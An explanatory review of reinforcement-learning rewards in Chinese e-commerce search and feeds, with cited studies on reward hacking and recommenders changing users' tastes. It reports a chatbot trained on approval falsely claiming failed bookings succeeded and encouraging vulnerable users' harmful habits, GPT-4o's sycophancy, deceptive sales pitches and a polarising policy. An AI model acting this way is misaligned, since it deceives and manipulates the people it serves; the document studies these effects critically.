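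In *OneSearch-V2*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the search system for the shopping section of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They dropped an earlier reward model because it had learned from a small sample of users and was vulnerable to reward hacking. Their new reward is the sum of a relevance grade from 0 to 3, a calibrated click rate between 0 and 1, and a bonus if the shopper clicked or bought the product. The paper sets the bonus at 3 for an order and 4 for a click, but it argues that orders should count for more, so the two figures are probably swapped.

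With either order of the bonuses, a click outweighs relevance. A mismatched product the shopper clicked earns at least 1 + 3 = 4, while an excellent match the shopper passed over earns less than 4.

The relevance grade can also reflect goals other than relevance. During a sales festival, Kuaishou wanted to give newer merchants more traffic, so its engineers raised the relevance reward of those merchants' products by one, and the products moved up significantly. With this increase, a mismatched product would have earned the reward of a related one. Chen and colleagues present the adjustment as a useful way to serve changing business goals. Anyone auditing such a system would need the history of these adjustments, because a reward labelled "relevance" might include a promotion.

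In live tests, the system without the new reward raised orders by 1.57% over the previous version, and the full system raised them by 2.11%. Human raters who examined 3,200 pairs of queries and products found that relevance improved by 1.01% with the first system and 1.65% with the full one, so here orders rose without a loss of relevance.

*Retrieval-GRPO* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Taobao search system that represents queries and products as vectors and retrieves the products nearest to the query. GRPO tunes it in much the same way as systems that write IDs. A language model with 42 billion parameters judges how well each product matches the query. The reward also includes a quality score, based on past transactions and satisfaction measures, and a bonus for products that keyword search would miss. The bonus serves the search engine as a whole, since a retrieval channel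 that repeats another's results adds little.

| System | What earns the reward | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, Taobao search | Predicted clicks × predicted conversion | One product ID |
| Chen and colleagues, Kuaishou search | Relevance, click rate, logged clicks and orders | One product ID |
| Zhu and colleagues, Tmall search | Logged clicks, orders and displays | One product ID |
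| Zou and colleagues, JD.com feed | Predicted preference, if the product is relevant | One product ID |
| Liu and colleagues, Taobao search | Relevance, quality, difference from keyword results | One retrieved product |

None of these systems plans over a session. The model makes a series of decisions only in the sense that it generates an ID in several steps, and the series ends when the ID is complete. The reward doesn't depend on whether the shopper goes to the next page, what they buy there or whether they come back. GenRec learns from whole pages of logged behaviour in its supervised stage, but its reinforcement learning stage scores single products.

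These systems therefore optimize over a shorter horizon than the 2018 session model, which could credit the first page for a sale on the second. In the first cola example, they would choose ordering A, which sells more on the first page, even though ordering B sells more overall. They also lack that model's incentive to hold back good products so that people keep looking. The main risk is now what a policy might learn from a faulty score for one product, rather than what it might do over many pages.

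### Reward hacking in JD.com's feed

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving the designers' intended goal. Zou and colleagues saw a risk of it in GenRec. Their reward model, which estimates a shopper's preference for a product on a scale from 0 to 1, could give a fairly high score to a real product unrelated to the shopper's interests. They therefore added a relevance gate, which sets the reward to zero when a product isn't relevant enough. They also gave any product the shopper had clicked or ordered the highest score in its group, in case the reward model had underrated it.

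Their tests show the effects of the gate and of a supervised term, which keeps training the model to write the products that shoppers really chose:

| Training | Hit rate, top 50 | Reward score, first product | Invalid IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.9% | 0.103 | 4.96% |
| GRPO with gate | 72.5% | 0.118 | 6.03% |
| GRPO with gate and supervised term | 74.4% | 0.121 | 2.68% |
| GRPO without gate | 69.8% | 0.105 | 1.75% |
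| GRPO without gate, with supervised term | 70.2% | 0.107 | 1.96% |

Plain GRPO with the gate raised the reward score by about 15% but also produced more invalid IDs. Adding a supervised term, which trains the model to imitate real choices, reduced the rate of invalid IDs from 6.03% to 2.68%. The reward was the same in both runs, so the drop came from the supervised term. This term kept the model close to IDs that exist and also improved the hit rate.

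Zou and colleagues describe the runs without the gate as "reward hacking". These runs produced the fewest invalid IDs, but they found fewer of the products that shoppers went on to choose than the model did before reinforcement learning. The policy had learned to generate IDs for real but irrelevant products. Choosing a version only by its rate of invalid IDs would therefore have meant choosing the worst one.

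The gate may explain why invalid IDs increased. It removes the small reward that a real but irrelevant product would otherwise get. An invalid ID presumably gets no reward even without the gate, so adding the gate weakens the policy's incentive to generate real products. Zou and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The label does not fully fit, because a policy that exploits its reward model should get a high score from it, and the runs without the gate scored lower than those with it. The runs without the gate did show the worrying pattern of scoring higher than the supervised model while finding fewer of the right products, but the gain in reward was small.

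In a month of live tests on JD.com's homepage, the supervised model raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% over the existing system. Adding the gate, the supervised term and GRPO increased those gains to 9.5% and 8.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the generative model, and reinforcement learning added about a percentage point. JD.com deployed the version trained with reinforcement learning.

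### When the reward model misjudges products

Several of the same JD.com researchers traced a similar problem to their reward model's training data in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They used a production ranker's click predictions as the reward. The ranker had learned from logs of products that earlier systems displayed, so it was less reliable on new and rarely shown products and could score a popular item above the one the shopper actually chose. Given one clicked and one unclicked product, it scored the clicked one higher about 76% of the time.

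Under standard GRPO, the average best click score among the model's top ten products rose from 0.198 to 0.216. But the hit rate, the share of cases in which the shopper's next product was among those ten, fell from 11.01% to 10.39%, and invalid IDs rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. Adding a supervised term brought the hit rate back up to 11.06% and raised the click score to 0.239, but invalid IDs were still at 0.59%. When the team enlarged the training set under standard GRPO, the hit rate dropped sharply, and they had not yet found a reliable remedy.

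Their method, AdaGRPO, uses the reward only when a training example passes two tests:

- The model must find the example hard, meaning that the product the shopper chose falls outside the top third of the model's own ranking.
- The ranker must seem reliable on it, meaning that it puts the chosen product in its top third and puts five products written for other shoppers in its bottom tenth.

On every other example, the model learns only by imitation. With both tests, the final hit rate was 11.63%, and 0.27% of IDs were invalid.

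Xu and colleagues support the two tests with an analysis of where the chosen product ranked among 50 candidates. Its average position was 15.8 under the model and 15.3 under the ranker, so the ranker hardly helped. On the hard examples, the ranker moved it from 30th to 19th. However, the team had picked those examples because the model ranked the chosen product low, so even a random order would have raised it to around 25th. The second test also keeps only cases in which the ranker did well, which almost guarantees an improvement. The results after training are better evidence that the method works.

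The reward scores predicted the live results poorly. The version with GRPO and a supervised term had the highest click scores, but in a test from 1 to 15 March it made no significant difference to product page views, click-through rate or time spent. AdaGRPO had somewhat lower click scores, but in a test from 24 to 31 March it raised effective product page views by 0.43%, click-through rate by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant. Xu and colleagues caution that the tests do not compare the two methods directly, because they ran in different weeks against different control groups. They do not report purchases for either test.

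Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they changed only the judge. Before reinforcement learning, their system retrieved 48.00% of the right products for general queries. Training with the large language model as judge raised this to 49.35%, while training with a small relevance model lowered it to 47.40%.

The weak judge appeared to help slightly on a second measure, the share of retrieved products that a relevance model graded as good. That share rose from 63.44% to 63.67% with the weak judge and to 65.91% with the strong one. Liu and colleagues' human evaluation matters more, because a policy trained against one relevance model will tend to do well when another grades it. On 2,000 difficult queries, such as a request for an alternative to Sony's PS5 controller, annotators found that the share of highly relevant products was 9.14 percentage points higher than under the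 existing system. This is good evidence that shoppers got more of what they had asked for, though the evaluation did not cover whether the products were good value.

### Suggesting what to search for

A query gives a shopper some protection, because both the shopper and the platform can see whether the results match it. Taobao also writes queries for users, suggesting searches on its homepage before they type anything. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model that now writes many of these suggestions. The model takes the user's recent searches and clicks, along with details such as age, gender, occupation and city, and generates a ranked list of suggestions in ordinary language, without semantic IDs.

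The reward for each suggestion combines its predicted click rate, its overlap with the wording of reference queries and whether its length is suitable. Another reward, for the whole list, favours correct formatting and penalises repetition. Unlike the product systems, the model is therefore optimised for the list as a whole, but not for what happens after the list appears.

Plain GRPO, which gives the entire list one score, made the suggestions narrower. In the version that writes its list directly, the number of different product categories per user fell from 7.5 with the supervised model to 4.7. The model matched the exact wording of users' real queries more often but covered fewer of the categories that interested them. Scoring each suggestion separately improved both wording matches and coverage of those categories, and raised the number of categories to 6.7. That is still somewhat less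 variety than the supervised model offered, and users have no way to notice the missing categories.

In a 30-day live test, orders credited to the suggestions rose by 10.31%, GMV credited to them by 10.68%, and seven-day retention by 3.73%. The number of people using search rose by only 0.20%, so some of the credited orders may have come from people who would have typed a similar query themselves. Retention was not part of the reward, so its rise is somewhat better evidence that the suggestions helped users than if the policy had been trained to increase it, though habit could still explain part of the rise. The test compared the whole new system with the old one, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to these increases.

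The click model used to compute the reward learns from new logs every day, and the policy then trains against the updated version. In a ten-day test, the daily updates raised click-through rate. They also create a feedback loop. If yesterday's suggestions prompted people to look at handwoven sachets, today's click model will record an interest in sachets, and the policy will get more reward for suggesting them again, even if the suggestions created the interest.

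Suggested queries also weaken the protection that a query normally gives. Someone who taps the suggested query "handwoven sachet" will probably see results that match it perfectly, and a relevance model will grade them as excellent. But the platform chose the words, so the match shows only that the search engine found what the platform suggested.

### What a conversation can change

A conversational shopping assistant can influence shoppers in more ways than a ranked list or a suggested query can. It can describe products itself instead of leaving that to the sellers' listings, explain why one is better, leave out a drawback and answer an objection. By asking "Do you care more about battery life or the camera?" it can change the criteria a shopper uses to compare phones. It can also reply when a shopper is reluctant, as the matchmaking service's sales agent did in Chen's study of simulated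 customers.

A generative search model could help shoppers a great deal because, unlike a ranked list, it can tell them that the cheaper kettle will do or that they have misunderstood a specification. But a reward model trained on clicks and orders gives no reward for an honest answer that ends in no purchase. Adding a relevance grade wouldn't fix this, because the search model can still describe a relevant product misleadingly.

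A reward described as user satisfaction may measure something else. Zhan and colleagues introduce reinforcement learning as a way to optimise signals of user satisfaction, but their reward is predicted clicks times predicted conversion. Zou and colleagues also speak of satisfaction, but they use a model's estimate of preference. Neither reward includes a shopper's own opinion of a purchase.

Asking users to rate a conversation would get closer, but as with product ratings, the timing matters. A shopper who rates an assistant's advice about a phone right after reading it can judge whether the answer was clear, polite and convincing, but much of what they believe about the phone at that point may have come from the assistant.

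## Checking whether the policy gains by changing its users

A ranking policy can earn more by finding products that suit its users, or by changing its users so that they want more profitable products. Seeing a product can change what a person later wants, and some wants earn a platform more than others, so a policy whose reward counts later visits can increase that reward by encouraging the profitable ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, credit this concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who raised it in 2019, and apply it to media feeds. Whether it also applies to a shop depends on how engineers design the policy, and a small example shows which design choices matter.

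### A premium item that loses on one visit and wins on two

Suppose a shop displays one of two items at each visit. The basic item costs 20 and sells to 20% of the shoppers who see it. The premium item costs 60. It sells to 5% of shoppers who have never seen it before and to 10% of those who saw it last time. Average sales per shopper are:

| Items displayed | First visit | Second visit | Total |
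|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, then basic | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Premium, then premium | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Basic, then premium | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Premium, then basic | 3 | 4 | 7 |

A policy optimized for one visit shows the basic item, because 4 is more than 3. A policy optimized for two visits shows the premium item both times, because it loses 1 on the first visit but gains 2 on the second.

These figures don't show whether the change was good for the shoppers. Some may have read about the premium item between visits and decided it was worth the money, while others may just have become used to the price. The reward is 9 in either case. For every hundred shoppers, the premium policy brings in 900 instead of 800, but it makes only 15 sales instead of 40, and people who would have liked the basic item never see it.

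### The design choices that create the incentive

The time horizon matters most. If a discount rate γ applies between visits, the totals are 4 + 4γ for the basic item and 3 + 6γ for the premium one, so the premium item has the higher total only when γ is above one half. Hu and colleagues set γ = 1 for Taobao, but that rate applied between the pages of one session, and their objective left out the next session. Readers of a system's documentation therefore need to know what the discount rate covers before they draw conclusions from its value.

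The choice of item also depends on whether the reward counts orders or money. If it counts orders, the basic item brings 0.40 expected orders over two visits and the premium item brings 0.15. The basic item stays ahead over any number of visits, because even after exposure the premium item sells only half as often.

A bonus for return visits can create the incentive even when the reward includes no later sales. Suppose the reward is today's sales plus 10 if the shopper comes back. Half of shoppers come back after seeing the basic item, but 65% come back after seeing the premium one, because seeing it made them want it. Adding today's sales to the expected bonus gives 4 + 5 = 9 for the basic item and 3 + 6.5 = 9.5 for the premium item. FeedRec's reward, described earlier, gave a small weight to quick returns. Such a bonus would equally favour an item that brought people back because they were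 pleased with it.

A policy's data about each user determines whom it can target. Suppose only half of shoppers respond to exposure, and the other half never buy the premium item more than 5% of the time. Showing the premium item twice to the unresponsive half earns 6. A policy that can't distinguish the groups averages 7.5 with the premium item and 8 with the basic one, so it shows everyone the basic item. A policy that can distinguish them shows the premium item only to the responsive half and averages 8.5. Personal data that helps a policy identify the sugar-free cola drinker also helps it identify people whose tastes will change.

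However, leaving the user out of the state doesn't remove the incentive to change users. In the original example, everyone responds to exposure, so a policy with no memory still earns more by always showing the premium item.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Nobody knows all these probabilities for a real shop, but the structure of the problem may be enough to tell whether the incentive can exist. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) work this out with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the system's decisions, its rewards and everything else that matters, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable, such as a user's opinion, if influencing that variable is a means of changing the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly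 when a path of arrows runs from a decision, through the variable, to a reward.

For the shop, the path in question is:

items displayed today → tastes at the next visit → sales at the next visit

If the reward includes sales at the next visit, the path from the shopper's later tastes to the reward is complete. A bonus for return visits also completes it, because tastes affect whether the shopper comes back. If the reward includes only today's sales, no arrow leads from later tastes to the reward, so the policy can't gain by influencing them.

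The theorem is more useful for ruling out the incentive than for showing that it exists. A complete path means that some set of probabilities would create an incentive, but the actual probabilities may not. When the shop in the example counts orders, the path is complete, yet the policy gains nothing by raising demand for the premium item. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Whoever draws the diagram also has to know which arrows belong in it, because a missing arrow can make an unsafe design look safe.

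Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that an obvious diagram of a recommender misses some paths because it has nodes for what the system records, such as clicks, but none for what the user thinks. In their example, Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The system's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. To complete the path, the diagram therefore needs a node for hidden interests, with an arrow from earlier recommendations to that node and another from it to later clicks.

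This leads to their definition of user tampering, which has two levels:

- User tampering is learnable if the system can influence the user's hidden interests and would earn more by doing so.
- A policy exploits user tampering if it makes a different recommendation, in at least one situation, from the one it would have learned to make had recommendations had no effect on later interests.

In the two-visit example, if exposure had no effect, the premium item would earn only 3 per visit and the policy would display the basic item. It displays the premium item because exposure changes people, so it exploits user tampering. A policy can meet this definition even when the user benefits, for example if it introduced someone to a better kettle because they would then buy more from the same maker. After a positive result, evaluators still have to judge whether the change benefited the shopper.

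### A policy that polarised simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its reward comes from clicks. Each simulated user has a starting probability of clicking on each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
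|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The state contained only how many items the algorithm had recommended from each source and how many of those the user had clicked.

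The trained policy treated left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leanings. During the second quarter, it recommended mainly right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the second half, it recommended mainly left-wing items, which these users now liked more than before. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. Exposure did not change centrists in this simulation, and the policy gave them what they already liked. The three phases also appeared with user profiles not used in training.

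Giving up early clicks can increase the total because later clicks become much more likely. A strong left user whose tastes never changed would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing items. At the 75% limit, the user would click on about 11 of 15.

Even so, the trained policy earned only slightly more reward than a simple alternative that chose at random for the first third of the sequence and then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising policy when a safer one earned nearly as much. The small gain also suggests that the incentive to polarise was weak. However, the comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the random recommendations came from the opposing side and so polarised people by chance.

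The researchers built the polarisation effect into the simulated users, so the experiment can't show that the effect exists in real people. It does show that an algorithm can discover such an effect from clicks alone, without any variable for political opinion. They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to converge on the best policy. The neural networks that large platforms use have no such guarantee and might not find that policy.

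### How selection can make short-sighted systems act far-sighted

An obvious precaution is to set the discount rate between visits to zero. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that this can fail. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if changing the users would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would come to act on it more often than by chance, and hidden if the algorithm never would. An algorithm may still not pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the strategy is too hard to learn or another strategy improves performance more.

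They tested this with a game with the same structure as the premium item. One action loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. An algorithm with γ = 0 should never take that action, and ordinary ones almost never did.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many copies of a learning system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the systems often learned to give up immediate reward for the later gain. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but selection between copies favoured those benefiting from their own earlier choices.

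A shop that compares versions of a ranking policy on live users can also end up selecting one that changes their tastes. Suppose each version keeps the same shoppers for two months, with one visit a month. A version that happens to favour the premium item earns 3 in the first month, when the others earn 4, and 6 in the second. If the engineers choose the best version after the first month, they discard it. If they choose on the second month's sales, they adopt it, although no version was trained to look beyond the current visit. The Microsoft experiment with degraded search results showed that tests need to run for weeks before people's dissatisfaction appears, but a longer test also gives changed tastes more time to count in a version's favour.

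Krueger and colleagues also found the problem without any selection, though less often. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 chose the action that lowers immediate reward most of the time. The algorithm tends to repeat its actions, so it mostly takes this one just after taking it on the previous step, when the delayed point from that step arrives. This makes the action look better than it is. The problem appeared only when the researchers set starting conditions that encouraged it, and from an ordinary start the algorithm always learned the short-sighted behaviour.

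They then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In this simulation, users always become more interested in whatever the system puts at the top, and people who like the top article become more likely to return. Population-based training, which selected for accurate predictions of what users would choose, raised accuracy faster and also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, so less accurate ones apparently couldn't benefit from changing users' interests.

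As one remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the copies between groups of users, so that no copy benefited from changes it had made. In a shop, this would mean regularly reassigning shoppers to different versions. Rotation worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reran the news simulation with a different remedy, scoring each system as if its recommendations had not affected users' preferences. Preferences still changed, but more slowly and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grow to like whatever they see more often. Accurate recommendations caused more drift because they repeat the same topics.

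The premium item can spread in the same unplanned way. If some shoppers have already seen it in an advertisement, it is worth 6 on their next visit, and even a policy that considers only that visit will display it. Because a policy can change shoppers' tastes without having an incentive to do so, a change in tastes is not evidence that the policy had one.

### Language models trained on users' approval

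*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar behaviour in chatbots. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

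In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise this 2% from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A shopping policy that displays the premium item only to responsive shoppers is similar, and a check based on averages could miss it too.

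In each therapy conversation the model gave only one reply, so it exploited a weakness the user already had rather than changing the user. The setting closest to the premium item had users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and then gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic.

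They also tried rewards that covered up to ten steps of a conversation. They expected more manipulation but found no significant increase compared with rewards that covered one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and think better methods would make manipulation more effective. For now, the result supports the suspicion that long-run strategies are hard to learn. It also suggests that a short horizon doesn't prevent deception, because a system can deceive a user in a single reply.

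A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small live test suggested users liked it, so the company went ahead with the release. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

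In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help, since people may tire of flattery. But if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by continued use, it would also reward the model for making people dependent on its praise.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Meta to train a chatbot on users' approval. Users of Meta AI can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the greatest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its tone became bubblier and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts,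 the model learned to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay with the service, can be much harder to model.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the setting closest to shopping. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches for electronics, using product descriptions from Amazon and 20 simulated customers who chose between rival pitches. After training on the customers' choices and comments, the Llama model's pitches beat the untrained version's about 56% of the time. Real people also preferred them in 56% of 925 comparisons. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. For the other model, Qwen, one training method raised that share from 0.91% to 1.43% but hardly improved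 sales.

The false claims therefore explain little of Llama's success, and Qwen's increase brought almost no commercial benefit. The finding still matters for a platform that generates millions of descriptions, because an additional 0.3% of them would mislead many people. But a misleading pitch changes what a shopper believes about one product on one occasion, and the study did not test whether it also changes what they want later.

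### Whether the argument holds for a shop

If a policy's reward ends with the session, the policy gets no direct credit for changing users' later tastes. This is a good reason to doubt that Taobao's 2018 search policy gains by changing its users, and the same applies to the newer generative systems, which score one product at a time.

It doesn't cover changes within a session, such as how a first page of expensive bottles affects what price seems reasonable on the second. It also doesn't cover the engineers' choice between versions, which can favour effects that no version was trained to produce. It is a weaker defence for feeds than for search, because FeedRec and similar systems deliberately reward return visits. Someone assessing a shop should therefore ask how the company selects and retrains its policies, as well as what reward it uses.

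Tastes may also change too slowly for a policy to learn from them. In the two-visit example, a single exposure doubles demand, which is a huge effect. Suppose each exposure instead adds 0.05 percentage points to the 5% chance of a sale. The premium item then needs 34 exposures before it earns more than the basic item on a single visit. Its total earnings don't move ahead until the 68th visit, which takes nearly 16 months for someone who shops once a week. With a discount factor of 0.95 between visits, the total never catches up.

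Noise makes such slow effects even harder to learn. Engineers would need about 1.5 million shoppers in each group to distinguish a 5% chance of a sale from a 5.05% chance by two standard errors. They would need only 220 in each group to detect the doubling in the original example.

But small effects can add up. After 34 exposures the chance of a sale is 6.7%, and a comparison with unexposed shoppers needs only about 1,500 people in each group. An algorithm that learns from one step at a time could easily miss the change, while a company that compares versions over many months could unknowingly choose the ones that cause it. Some expectations may also change faster than tastes, as expectations of a discount did in Rawat's simulated shop. The objection is probably sound for taste in furniture or clothes, but weaker for a shopper's sense of a normal price.

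Even when a policy has an incentive to change its users, it may not have learned to do so. Better predictions or fresher data may offer larger and easier gains, and the policy would learn to use those first. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish learnable tampering, which is a property of the problem, from exploited tampering, which is a property of a particular policy.

This defence is fair for a policy that engineers have examined, but it offers little reassurance about the next one. Krueger and colleagues got different behaviour from the same reward by changing only the training method. A more capable model might likewise find a strategy that its predecessor missed. The definition of exploited tampering suggests a direct check. Engineers can train the policy twice in a simulator, once with users whose tastes respond to what they see and once with users whose tastes stay fixed. If the two policies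 make different recommendations, the first one is using its influence over tastes. The check depends on how accurately the simulator models changes in taste, which engineers would have to estimate from real shoppers.

### What Taobao's logs show

In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020), some of them at Alibaba, analysed clicks, purchases and browsing records from users of the shopping platform Taobao. They looked for signs of an echo chamber, in which narrow recommendations reinforce a person's existing interests. They found a tendency towards one in what people clicked and a weaker tendency in what people bought.

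The difference makes sense if a click costs nothing and a purchase costs money. It also suggests that a policy rewarded for clicks would gain more from narrowing people's interests than one rewarded for orders would.

The study supports the claim that recommendations on a shopping platform can reinforce tastes, but it doesn't show that any policy had learned to do so for a later reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, preferences drifted even when the incentive was gone, and Taobao's logs could reflect the same kind of side effect. The live tests of Taobao's and JD.com's policies described earlier can't settle the question either, because their published results cover clicks, sales and visits but not what shoppers wanted before and after. The policies that have been shown to gain by changing users did so with simulated users.

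## Estimating and limiting changes in user preferences

A platform can replace a ranking policy that has changed its shoppers' tastes, but it can't easily restore those tastes. Engineers therefore need to estimate such changes before launch. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this from logs and how to train a policy that causes less change. Other researchers have proposed simpler or stricter remedies. All of these methods can reduce the platform's reward, and each fails in some cases.

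### From a log of choices to a forecast of tastes

Since logs don't record what people wanted, Carroll and colleagues infer it from choices. They assume a choice model in which the probability that someone picks an item from a page is proportional to e^(β × the item's value to that person). If a page shows two items worth 0.8 and 0.3 to someone, that person picks the better one 62% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 4.

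The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Engineers train a neural network on past histories. From what a user has seen and chosen so far, the network estimates the user's current preferences, and the choice model turns that estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real choices.
2. They take a real user's history and let the proposed policy select the next page. The network and the choice model produce a simulated choice from it.
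3. They add the page and the choice to the history and repeat. Many such runs show where the user's preferences are likely to go under the new policy.

The network has to handle histories that no real user has had, so the log should come from many different past policies. If a shop has always put discounted goods first, its log contains little evidence of how tastes would develop under a policy that didn't. Rawat's simulated shop, where customers nearly always expected some discount, had the same gap in its data.

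An inaccurate choice model is a bigger concern for a shop than for a video site. Someone who buys nappies for two years and then stops probably no longer needs them, but a choice model that ignores need, price and stock would infer a change in preference. When Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a wrong choice model, their preference estimates were nearly as good. A poorer choice model also predicted observed choices less well, so a platform could use its own data to compare several candidates.

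### Measuring the distance from a safe change

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a harmful change. They list a few changes that they trust, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far a policy departs from them:

distance = sum over all choices of (value under the policy's preferences − value under the safe preferences)

Suppose a simulated shopper chooses the same item twice. Under the new policy, the shopper values it at 0.5 the first time and 0.8 the second. Under the safe shift, the values would have been 0.5 and 0.55. The distance is (0.5 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.55) = 0.25.

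The formula keeps the sign of each difference. If the policy had instead made the shopper tire of the item, so that its second value was 0.3, the distance would have been −0.25. The average over both kinds of shopper could therefore be zero even though everyone's tastes had changed. This makes the measure better at detecting policies that gain from changed tastes than at measuring how much tastes change.

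One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is "natural" change, which would ideally mean the way tastes would develop if people could see and weigh everything on offer. Since nobody can observe that, Carroll and colleagues instead use the tastes people would develop if the system showed them random items.

To penalise the distance in training, they give the policy credit for how its choices look under the safe preferences as well as under the current ones:

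training score = current value + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. In the two-visit example from the previous section, showing the premium item twice earned 3 + 6 = 9, and showing the basic item twice earned 8. Under the user's initial tastes, the premium item would have earned 3 + 3 = 6, and the basic item would still have earned 8. If ν₂ is zero, the scores are 9 + 6ν₁ and 8 + 8ν₁, so the basic item scores higher when ν₁ exceeds one half.

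The natural baseline is more lenient. If the shop picked one of the two items at random, half the shoppers would have seen the premium item on the first visit, and the premium item would then earn 4.5 on the second. With ν₁ at zero, the scores are 9 + 7.5ν₂ and 8 + 8ν₂, so the policy switches to the basic item only if ν₂ exceeds 2, four times the penalty needed under the other baseline.

### What the simulation found

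Carroll and colleagues trained their user model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The simulated users drift towards tastes that they expect the system to satisfy. In two regions of the space of possible tastes, they also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The team then compared policies that consider only the next step with policies that plan ahead:

| Policy | Value under current tastes | Under initial tastes | Under natural tastes | Published sum |
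|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Measured by the sum, the unpenalised far-sighted policy did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than the penalised far-sighted one. Users of the unpenalised far-sighted policy were choosing items that were worth nothing to them, judged by their original tastes.

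The penalised policy ranked first on the sum it was trained to maximise, so its ranking is weak evidence that its users were better off. The comparison between the two unpenalised policies is fairer, but the researchers had built in regions of predictable taste so that a far-sighted policy could gain by shifting users' preferences, a gain that may not exist in a real shop.

The penalty also reduced value under current tastes, a proxy for engagement, by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though few platforms would consider it small.

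These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users work. When the team used the learned user model for both, the penalised policy still had the higher estimated score, 15.15 to 7.17. The true scores were 15.52 and 3.36, so the estimate for the worse policy was more than double its true score. A platform could use such a model to rank policies, but approving one because its estimated score cleared a fixed threshold would be rash.

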